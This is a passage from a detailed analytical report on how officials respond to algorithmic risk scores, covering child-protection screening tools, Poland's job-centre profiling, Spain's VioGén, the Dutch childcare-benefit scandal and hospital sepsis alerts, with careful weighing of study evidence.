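The analysis also leaves out other children, partly because of technical problems with the random assignment, and about a third of those originally randomised are missing. The two remaining groups look similar in age, past reports and earlier hospital visits, so there is no sign that the exclusions caused the result.

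The findings on race are the weakest. When teams couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and when they could see it, this gap almost disappeared. But the study included only 170 Black children, and once the researchers split them by score and group, some comparisons relied on as few as 23. Earlier drafts also reported strong statistical evidence that the tool narrowed gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. That evidence came from a software error, and the corrected differences could be due to chance.

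Another calculation by the researchers suggests that the true benefit may be smaller than the estimate. It assumed that teams knew exactly which children would come to the most harm and investigated those children. Even with this knowledge, they would have done better than the real teams with scores only if an investigation lowered a child's harm by more than half a standard deviation, which is as large as the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children in the study. So either a single investigation does a great deal of good or luck inflated the estimate.

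### What changed in Allegheny County

Allegheny gave the tool to all its screeners at once, so researchers have had to compare decisions before and after its introduction. The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, for the first independent evaluation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they used interrupted time series, which checks whether outcomes depart from their earlier trend when a policy begins. With only 17 months of follow-up, they could easily have missed modest effects. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the results suggest that screeners chose more accurately whom to investigate, especially among white children. Grimon and Mills add that racial gaps narrowed but the effect on children's welfare was less clear.

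Rittenhouse and colleagues used a much longer record, with nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 that screeners could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After it was introduced, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

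The gap between Black and white families narrowed most among those scoring 18 to 20, where it fell by 6 points from about 9. The default applied to these families, and investigations of them became more common. Screeners had been less likely to investigate high-scoring white families than high-scoring Black families, so applying the same rule to every high score narrowed the gap largely by increasing investigations of white families. Across all scores, the share of reports investigated hardly changed for white families and fell by about 4 points for Black families. The overall gap partly reopened in later years, but the reduction among high-scoring families lasted.

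Gaps in foster-care removals within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 percentage points. Investigators never saw the score, so the tool could have caused this only by changing which families they visited. To allow for other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared these reports with the abuse reports that the county always investigated. The resulting estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

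They also counted two kinds of apparent mistake, as a share of all reports where screeners had a choice.

| Apparent mistake | White, before → after | Black, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a removal within six months | 1.5% → 1.2% | 3.0% → 2.7% |
| Investigation, but no removal within six months | 37.0% → 35.6% | 42.8% → 41.2% |
| Investigation, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% → 17.8% | 24.8% → 20.2% |

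Every figure improved, and the researchers conclude that the tool probably benefited children of both races. But the table identifies mistakes only by what the agency later did. It therefore misses children who suffered at home without anyone noticing, and its second row counts an investigation as a mistake even if it got a family useful help without a removal. The study has no independent measure of harm comparable to Colorado's hospital records. The figures are also simple before-and-after comparisons, though it is somewhat reassuring that investigation errors rose over the same period among the abuse reports that the tool did not affect.

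Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the AFST under contract and still work with the county. Vaithianathan also led development of the Colorado tool. Their involvement is a good reason to want replications by people with no stake in the tool, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

In interviews with Cheng, Kawakami and colleagues, published in 2022, Allegheny screeners said they corrected for shortcomings in the AFST score. Cheng and colleagues also compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone, and credited the screeners with reducing racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide alone.

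The two findings are compatible, because screeners with the tool may have treated Black and white families more equally than screeners without it did, and more equally than the tool alone would have. The interviews are good evidence that workers did not see themselves as simply following the score, but they can't establish whether the workers' corrections were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, though less so when a technical fault had made the scores wrong.

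### Different responses in other counties

In a newer trial, high scores did lead to more intervention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who could see a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

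We would expect this pattern if supervisors accepted the score without question. It differs from the pattern in Colorado, where teams used the score but didn't treat high scorers differently. The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than hospital records, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated a similar tool in 2022, probably in Douglas County, Colorado. *Douglas County Decision Aid*, by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, reports that a year-long randomised trial began there in February 2019. Grimon and Mills cite the 2022 study as an example of workers intervening more or deliberating longer when they have a tool, but neither happened in their own trial. One possible reason for intervening more is that workers fear missing a child in danger more than making a needless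 visit, so new information tends to push them towards acting.

The least encouraging results come from a large county in the western United States where, from December 2021, a technical limitation meant that only morning teams could see a risk score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares these teams with afternoon teams. It reports that the tool slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less formal kind of investigation, but had no clear effect on high-risk families. The effects faded even though teams consulted the tool more often over time, possibly out of routine.

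The study is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Morning teams investigated 48% of their cases and afternoon teams 37%, but the two dealt with somewhat different reports. Because time records were unreliable, the researchers couldn't tell morning from afternoon meetings before the tool arrived, so they couldn't check whether the gap already existed. Many of their estimates instead compare meetings where staff chose to use the tool with meetings where they did not, and the paper is inconsistent about whether investigations of the lowest-risk families rose or fell. The study supports the view that a score without a default may change little, but can't establish it.

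Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could strengthen the effect with a rule like Allegheny's, under which teams would have to give reasons for leaving a high-scoring family alone.

### Surveillance of poor families

Some critics think a stronger effect would be worse. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Eubanks and Keddell, who see these tools as part of the growing surveillance of families, or as a technical answer to deeper problems. The models learn from government records, and poor families tend to have more of them. The AFST uses records from the courts, the jail and other county services. The Colorado tool's registry entry lists food-stamp records and refused benefit applications among its data. Private help doesn't create such records, so a family that can pay for it may get a lower score than a poorer family in equal danger.

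Oregon decided to stop using a tool and California decided to abandon plans for one, partly because of worries about Black families in particular. Defenders reply that decisions made with a tool should be compared with those workers make without one. An agency official told StateScoop that the data are biased but that workers still make less biased decisions with these tools than by gut feeling alone. Jason Baron, who led the Northampton trial, said that the models leave out race and that he had not found wider racial gaps in foster care.

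The Allegheny and Northampton results support the defenders on race but don't answer the objection about poverty, because a model can leave out race and still give high scores to families who rely on public services. The evidence on poverty is mixed. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Parker and colleagues (2022) found that investigations of poorer families increased in some counties that adopted such tools, while disparities narrowed in others. Eiermann (2024), using data from 121 counties, found narrower racial gaps but possibly more intervention in poor families. Both studies examined tools that agencies used after deciding to investigate, so their findings may not apply to hotline decisions.

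In a Colorado county, teams working without scores investigated low-income children about as often as other children with similar predicted risk. Grimon and Mills calculated that if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more low-income and Hispanic children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them.

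A narrower rule covering only the highest scores would also have achieved little once teams had the tool. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams left alone, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams could not see the score, and only about 0.1 when they could. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, but it suggests that teams with a score were already finding most of the children an automatic rule would have caught.

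## Where have officials followed scores almost automatically?

Counsellors in Poland's job centres accepted a computer's classification of unemployed people in 99.4% of cases during the scheme's first half-year. Spanish police reportedly leave 95% of automatic ratings unchanged when they assess the danger to women from violent partners. Officials in both countries could decide otherwise. Child-protection teams in Colorado, by contrast, consulted a score but did not automatically follow it.

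Figures like these suggest automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. But an official who accepts a rating after checking it carefully leaves the same record as one who accepts it without checking. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes and did not make predictions, so it does not belong with these cases, although people often mention it alongside them.

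### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". People in the first profile mainly got help finding vacancies. Those in the second could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of the unemployed were in the third profile and could get almost nothing.

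The profile came from a 24-question form. The software filled in eight answers, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person and ticked the other 16. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The points counted towards two totals, "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", which determined the profile.

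*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) shows that the designers treated "employment potential" as a hidden trait, much as a psychologist treats intelligence, and never properly tested whether the form measured it. The tool was therefore not strictly a risk-prediction model. A predictive tool would have estimated the chance that someone would still be unemployed after, say, a year, and the labour ministry could have checked the estimates against what happened. The case is still useful here because a formula proposed a category and a human could change it.

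To change it, the counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and a message highlighted in green warned that the system recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes that December, and 69% of those in 2015 took four minutes or less, so even a short justification could add a good deal to the time spent on a case.

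In the first half-year, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. About half of the counsellors never changed one, and in almost a third of job centres nobody did. These figures come from the ministry's computer records, so the count itself is reliable. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think changes probably became more common later.

### Did the counsellors agree with the computer?

In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one counsellor in each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. About 58% always or mostly corrected it, 9% corrected it about half the time, and 33% mostly or always left it alone.

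These are counsellors' own accounts from the scheme's last year, after the ministry had added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage corrections. They still suggest that counsellors in 2014 corrected fewer than half of the results they thought wrong. If they had corrected at least half, the 0.58% correction rate would mean they doubted little more than one result in a hundred. That is hard to believe, because the form listed more than 20 obstacles to finding work but left out homelessness and a criminal record, and 61% of the surveyed counsellors said that at least half of their interviews included answers that fitted none of the options.

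Counsellors used their judgement earlier in the process, when they filled in the form. One told the researchers that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such workarounds as one reason staff who disliked the algorithm rarely overruled it openly.

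The override rate therefore understates how much the counsellors decided. Some of their hidden decisions pushed homeless people towards the profile with the least help, so these decisions did not always protect people from a crude formula. The people being interviewed had little chance to object, because the ministry advised counsellors to conceal the list of answers and people could not appeal against their profile.

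A classification could also suit the counsellor. One said of people in the third profile, "I don't have to take care of them", which left her more time for those she thought she could help. Each counsellor had so many clients that this is an understandable reason to accept a classification, but it isn't evidence that the classification is right.

The ministry nevertheless argued in its documents that the tool worked, since job-centre staff had raised no mass objection to the classifications and counsellors had changed only 0.58% of them. It acknowledged in the same documents that staff avoided making changes.

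Poland's national audit office concluded that the lack of support for people in the third profile helped to keep them unemployed. It is unclear how much profiling contributed, because job centres already had too little money to help everyone before the tool arrived. The Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government withdrew it the following year.

### VioGén and the danger from a violent partner

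Spain's police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has been violent to his partner or former partner will be violent to her again. An officer asks the woman a set of questions, adds information from other sources, and enters the answers. The software returns a risk level, which until recently was one of five, from "not appreciable" to "extreme". El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reports more than eight million ratings since the Interior Ministry launched the system in 2007. Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (2026) reports about 109,000 active cases in September 2026.

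Each risk level comes with a set of police measures. At the lowest level, officers check discreetly on the woman from time to time. She should have police protection around the clock at the highest level, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026). An officer who thinks the software has underestimated the danger can raise the level by hand.

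According to the most widely quoted figure on VioGén, officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this figure that the decision is "being left to an algorithm". But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, and the ministry has since recalibrated the questionnaire. Changing 5% of levels is also nearly nine times the early Polish rate. As in Poland, the official who receives the result has entered many of the answers behind it, so we should expect some agreement even from an officer who thinks hard about every case.

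### What outsiders could find out about VioGén

Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered the ministry a free, confidential audit of the system in 2018. According to Eticas (2024), that audit never took place, so it began an external one in 2021. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) also reports that the government refused to open the algorithm to outside auditors and had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked.

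Eticas had no access to the software, so it tried to reconstruct how VioGén worked, partly by interviewing women who had been through the process. About 80% of them reported problems with the system, and only 35% knew their own risk level. Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, and women in touch with such a group may have had different experiences from other women in the system. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but the percentages may not hold more widely.

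According to ABC News, the audit also found that between 2003 and 2021, partners or former partners killed 71 women whom the system had rated at medium risk or below. (The period begins four years before VioGén did.) BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes one such case. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén, que ampliará sus indicadores* (2026) describes another, that of a 33-year-old woman in Málaga province whose rating was "low".

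Deaths at the lower levels do not by themselves show that the ratings are poor. When the high-risk group is small, most of the worst outcomes can fall outside it, as with New Mexico's violence flag. To judge VioGén, one would need to know how many women were at each level, what happened to them afterwards, and how officers would have rated them without the software. Neither the audit nor the news reports could establish the last of these.

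The official reply has been that the formula is simple and that people make the decisions. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch in writing that the formula gives more weight to factors that research has linked to repeat violence, but he declined to disclose it. Fernando Miró, whose university team is testing the system under contract, told El Español that the ministry had made it a firm condition that an algorithm cannot decide alone. The 95% figure doesn't contradict that rule, because it measures what officers do under it.

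Belén Crego, the police official in charge of the system, also points to a fall of more than 20% in killings since Spain began to count them. The count began before VioGén did, and much else in Spain's response to partner violence has changed since, so the fall is weak evidence of the ratings' effect.

### The revised VioGén

The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported in January that the government had announced a major overhaul. The new software, VioGén 2, had been running since October 2024, and new rules for police took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The rules abolish the "not appreciable" level, so every woman with an active case now has at least a "low" rating, according to a summary by the trade union CCOO. This removes the most dangerous kind of false reassurance but gives officers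 no new reason to question the other four levels.

Officials are planning a larger change to the risk factors. They plan to add attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, digital abuse and threats to kill the couple's children, and to drop some factors that no longer predict anything. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry was still preparing the new rating protocol in early December 2026 and that the next government will have to introduce it. There seems to be no public figure for how often officers change a rating under VioGén 2.

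### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a model that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One of its fields was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls this racial profiling and says the wider process ruined thousands of lives.

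Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official reviewed high-risk files by hand but did not learn why a file had scored high. A reviewer in that position can look for errors in the application, but if the score is high for a bad reason, such as the applicant's nationality, she can't discount it because she doesn't know that nationality contributed.

No published figure seems to exist for how often reviewers cleared a flagged family, so the Dutch case is weaker evidence of automatic compliance than the Polish one. It better supports the claim that human review can fail because reviewers lack the information they need.

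The model helped choose which families officials examined, but what happened to those families afterwards depended mostly on other factors, such as the repayment rule. For years the tax authority reclaimed a full year's benefit over small faults, such as failing to prove that the parents had paid their own share of the childcare costs. A hypothetical family that received €10,000 in benefit and couldn't document €400 of its own contribution would have had to repay all €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have required only a few hundred euros. Families fell into debt, and some lost their jobs or homes.

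People could also come under suspicion without the model. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives odds ratios that compare the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with those for other benefit recipients. An odds ratio of 1 means that both groups are equally likely to be selected. If officials select 20% of one group and 4% of another, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 24, so the odds ratio is 6.

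| How people came under suspicion | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| High score from the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| High score and a large benefit | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation by the anti-fraud team (CAF) | 16.10 | not available |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on the fraud blacklist (FSV) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The disparity was largest in the anti-fraud team's investigations, which were separate from the model. Switching the model off in 2014 would have left that team in place, along with the blacklist and the recovery rules. But a family that the model flagged had more chances to be labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, so part of the bias in the later stages may have started with the score. The ratios also can't separate the effect of the nationality field from the effects of other facts in the file that correlate with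 foreign descent.

The model seems to have directed an already suspicious institution towards foreign families, and the recovery rules seem to have ruined families it suspected. Better reviewers might have spared some families, but a proportionate recovery rule would have spared far more of them the worst harm, including those the model never flagged.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to show that a city could use such a model responsibly. Its Smart Check program used 15 data points and a record of past cases to estimate which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. An employee then checked each flagged application, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

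Amsterdam tested the model for bias before using it on real applicants, found some, and revised the model. It then ran a live pilot from April to August 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city then scrapped the system. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

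The two accounts differ on how clear the bias was, but in both, the city had failed to show that the revised model was fair and stopped before using it at full scale. People close to the project still disagreed about whether it could have worked. Pulitzer Center quotes one critic who saw "fundamental" problems that nobody could fix, while Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the system could improve efficiency and remove bias.

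Checking flags one at a time would probably not have exposed the problem. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men submit applications with nothing wrong in them, and the model flags 120 of the women and 80 of the men. An employee investigates all 200 and correctly clears them. But 40 more women than men have been investigated needlessly, and she couldn't see that from any single file. The disparity becomes visible only when someone counts the errors by group, as Lighthouse Reports did for age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood.

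Even that count has a weakness, because it treats the caseworkers' decision on each application as correct. If caseworkers are harder on some applicants than on others, a flag that matches their prejudice will count as correct.

### Why judges override more often

The cases in Poland, Spain and the Netherlands suggest that officials go along with a score because they have little time and departing from it takes extra work. They may not see the reasons behind the score, and they may expect to be blamed if they depart from it and turn out to be wrong. An agency can also remove the choice. At Sweden's social insurance agency, a high enough score triggered an investigation automatically, according to Computer Weekly.

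American judges often depart from recommendations under similar conditions. Kentucky's judges were just as rushed, did not see the points behind the scores and had to give a reason for refusing the recommended leniency, yet they refused it about half the time. So haste, unexplained scores and a duty to justify departures may all contribute to compliance, but they are not enough to produce it.

Kentucky judges could justify departing from a score much more easily than Polish counsellors could, because "flight risk" was a sufficient reason. A Polish counsellor was warned that the system was tracking her decisions, and she had to write a justification for the ministry to read. How long a justification takes and who will read it seem to matter more than whether an official must give one.

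The role of blame is harder to assess, because fear of it could explain why Kentucky's judges refused leniency, but not why the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient when departing from the recommendation. Police officers in Spain may feel safer leaving the level alone than changing it, because they can put part of the blame on the software if something goes wrong. This is a guess that the 95% figure can't confirm.

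A better explanation may be that some officials have no standard of their own to check the score against. A judge has a statute, years of earlier cases and arguments from two lawyers, and she could set bail without a score. Polish law named the three profiles, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska stress that the rules for telling them apart existed only inside the algorithm. A counsellor could think that a client needed training, but it was hard to argue that the client belonged in the second profile when nothing outside the software defined it.

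This can only be a hypothesis, because the cases are few and differ in many ways. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish tool, doesn't single out one cause either, but groups the influences on staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. For laws that rely on a human in the loop, this means that the same formal power to override a score can be an effective check in a courtroom but have little effect in an overcrowded job centre.

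### What a low override rate can hide

How often officials leave a score's ratings unchanged is not enough to show whether they defer to it. For example, two hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 cases, and officials in both leave 95% of the ratings unchanged.

| Invented example, 1,000 cases each | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Official would have chosen the same rating unaided | 950 | 700 |
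| Official disagrees and changes the rating | 50 | 50 |
| Official disagrees but leaves it | 0 | 250 |
| Ratings left unchanged | 95% | 95% |

Officials in Office A overrule the software every time they disagree with it, while those in Office B defer to it in five disagreements out of six. The usual statistic is the same for both offices, even though a reformer who wanted more human control would find nothing to fix in Office A and a serious problem in Office B.

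Even Office B's officials are not necessarily wrong to follow the software, since its ratings may be more accurate than their own judgments in those 250 cases. Following it is a mistake only if an official had good reason for her doubts or accepted the rating without checking it.

To tell whether officials are deferring to a score or independently agreeing with it, we need to know what they would have decided without the software. An agency could ask them to record their own rating before they see the automatic one, or could withhold the automatic rating in a random share of cases. No such comparison seems to exist for the Polish tool or for VioGén. The closest evidence in child protection comes from Allegheny County, where screeners responded less strongly to faulty scores, which suggests that they were not simply accepting every score they saw.

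## Do hospital warning scores change what clinicians do and whether patients survive?

Hospital warning scores usually change what clinicians do, though often only slightly, and the evidence on whether they save lives is mixed. A doctor can usually just close an alert, whereas Polish counsellors had to type a justification for departing from the computer's classification. Hospitals therefore have more reason to worry about staff ignoring a score than about staff following it blindly. Most of the research concerns sepsis, which at least 1.7 million American adults develop each year.

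### What staff have to do when an alert fires

Sepsis is hard to recognise early because its first symptoms, such as fever, nausea and muscle pain, also occur in many milder illnesses. After an alert, a nurse or doctor has to look at the patient again, decide whether an infection is the likely cause and, if so, start treatment. *Patient Safety Practices Focused on Sepsis Prediction and Recognition*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, lists the steps in an official measure of good care. Within three hours of severe sepsis, staff should take blood cultures, give antibiotics and measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. If blood pressure drops, they should give fluids within three hours, and if it stays low, they should give drugs to raise it within six hours.

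Early treatment should help because sepsis can destroy organs within hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. If that figure is right, and 15% of a hospital's sepsis patients die, treating all of them an hour sooner would reduce the rate to about 14.4%, or six fewer deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients. An alert can contribute to this only if it is correct, nobody has already noticed the sepsis, and somebody acts on it. False alerts waste time and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which can cause allergic reactions, organ damage and new infections.

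### Epic's first model and alert fatigue

Many older alerts fire whenever a patient has two of four common warning signs, which a large share of hospital patients have at some point. As a result, some programs raise so many false alerts that staff turn them off without acknowledging them, says Karin Molander, an emergency doctor who chairs the non-profit Sepsis Alliance, in Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. This tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many is called alert fatigue.

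Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and produced alerts on 18% of all patients. Its AUC was only 0.63, and about one alert in eight was correct, according to figures in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

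Epic reported better AUCs, between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Halamka and Cerrato in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the outside researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that the company identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

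Staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If seven alerts in eight are false, staff have reason to ignore most of them, but they will also ignore correct alerts unless they can tell which ones those are. As a rough illustration, if a model flagged a third of sepsis patients and staff responded to 13% of correct and false alerts alike, about four in every 100 sepsis patients would get a response because of the model.

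### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. Epic can train it on each hospital's own past patients. The first version counted antibiotic orders among its predictors, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

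In the largest outside test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. All four had trained the model on local data, and the researchers ran the old version silently alongside it for comparison.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
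| AUC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model is better, with roughly half as many false alarms for each sepsis patient it finds. When it correctly flagged sepsis, its score typically crossed the alert threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which would leave enough time to act.

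The model still produces a lot of alerts. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Each hospital also has to set its own threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

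Even that 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model's scores are unreliable then if the patient has not yet had a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

The four-system study did not examine whether fewer patients died. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, posted in May 2026, estimates the effect on deaths in one health system that made Epic's model visible to clinicians in August 2024. The researchers used data from the previous 14 months to predict what would have happened without it. Over the next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with a predicted 1.82%. Fewer patients than predicted had long stays, and 43.5% received antibiotics, compared with a predicted 47.0%.

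A fall of a third in all hospital deaths is too large to credit to a sepsis alert. According to AHRQ's review, about one in three people who die in an American hospital had sepsis during their stay, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Sepsis patients accounted for nearly half of deaths in the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but even there the alert would have had to prevent more than two-thirds of the deaths among sepsis patients. The share of patients with sepsis also fell when the model went live, which suggests that the hospital was treating healthier patients or had changed in some other way. The model may have helped, but comparing four months with the preceding 14 can't show by how much.

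### TREWS and the doctors who responded quickly

The most encouraging results for a machine-learning sepsis alert come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. About 2,000 clinicians used it over two years at five academic and community hospitals. TREWS puts a note explaining the reasons for concern in the corner of the patient's electronic record, and clinicians can keep working without responding to it. At one of the hospitals, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

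Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38%, according to Halamka and Cerrato. Staff may have kept looking at alerts despite the low confirmation rate partly because there were fewer of them. Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, claims in a press release that the system cut false alerts to a tenth of the usual number.

Adams and colleagues then compared two groups among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics: those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, and the rest. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). It was 18.7% lower in relative terms, which implies a death rate of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without. Among patients whom the system also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points. Patients whose alerts were confirmed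 promptly also got antibiotics about 1.85 hours sooner.

The study compared patients whose sepsis alerts were confirmed quickly by a clinician with patients whose alerts were confirmed more slowly. It had no comparison group without the algorithm, so it does not show that the algorithm cut deaths by nearly 20%, as Scientific American's headline says. The speed of confirmation was also not assigned at random. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has a textbook case of sepsis, and slowly because the patient has several other serious illnesses that obscure the sepsis and make death more likely anyway. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly could therefore die less often even if the speed of the response had no effect on survival.

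| Invented example | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook cases, of whom 10% die | 600 | 250 |
| Confusing cases, of whom 20% die | 400 | 750 |
| Deaths per 1,000 patients | 140 | 175 |

Mortality is 20% lower in the first column only because it has more of the easier cases. To guard against this, Adams and colleagues tried to compare patients who looked alike in the records, by adjusting for how they presented and how ill they were. They also left out patients who were already on antibiotics when the alert fired, because the alert could not have hastened their first dose. These steps would correct the invented example if the records showed which cases were confusing. But they cannot correct for things the records don't include, such as how the patient looked to an experienced nurse or whether the ward was short of staff that night.

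The size of the result is another reason for caution. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, giving antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner should lower it by about 7%. That is well below the reported reduction of 18.7%, and below even the low end of its margin of error (9.4%). Prompt confirmation may have had other benefits, such as closer monitoring, or the 4% figure may be too low for these patients. But some of the difference is probably because the patients who got a fast response were already more likely to survive.

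Even if the whole benefit were real, it would be the benefit of responding to an alert quickly rather than slowly. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how patients fare with alerts and without them, and some of the doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours would have spotted the sepsis just as quickly without one. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Suchi Saria, who led TREWS's development, founded the company and runs it.

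### Who receives the warning

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit for TREWS's better record to its designers, who worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start. That is plausible, but TREWS and Epic's first model also differed in their training data, their definitions of sepsis and the support their hospitals gave them. Studies of other systems show more clearly how the route a warning takes can matter.

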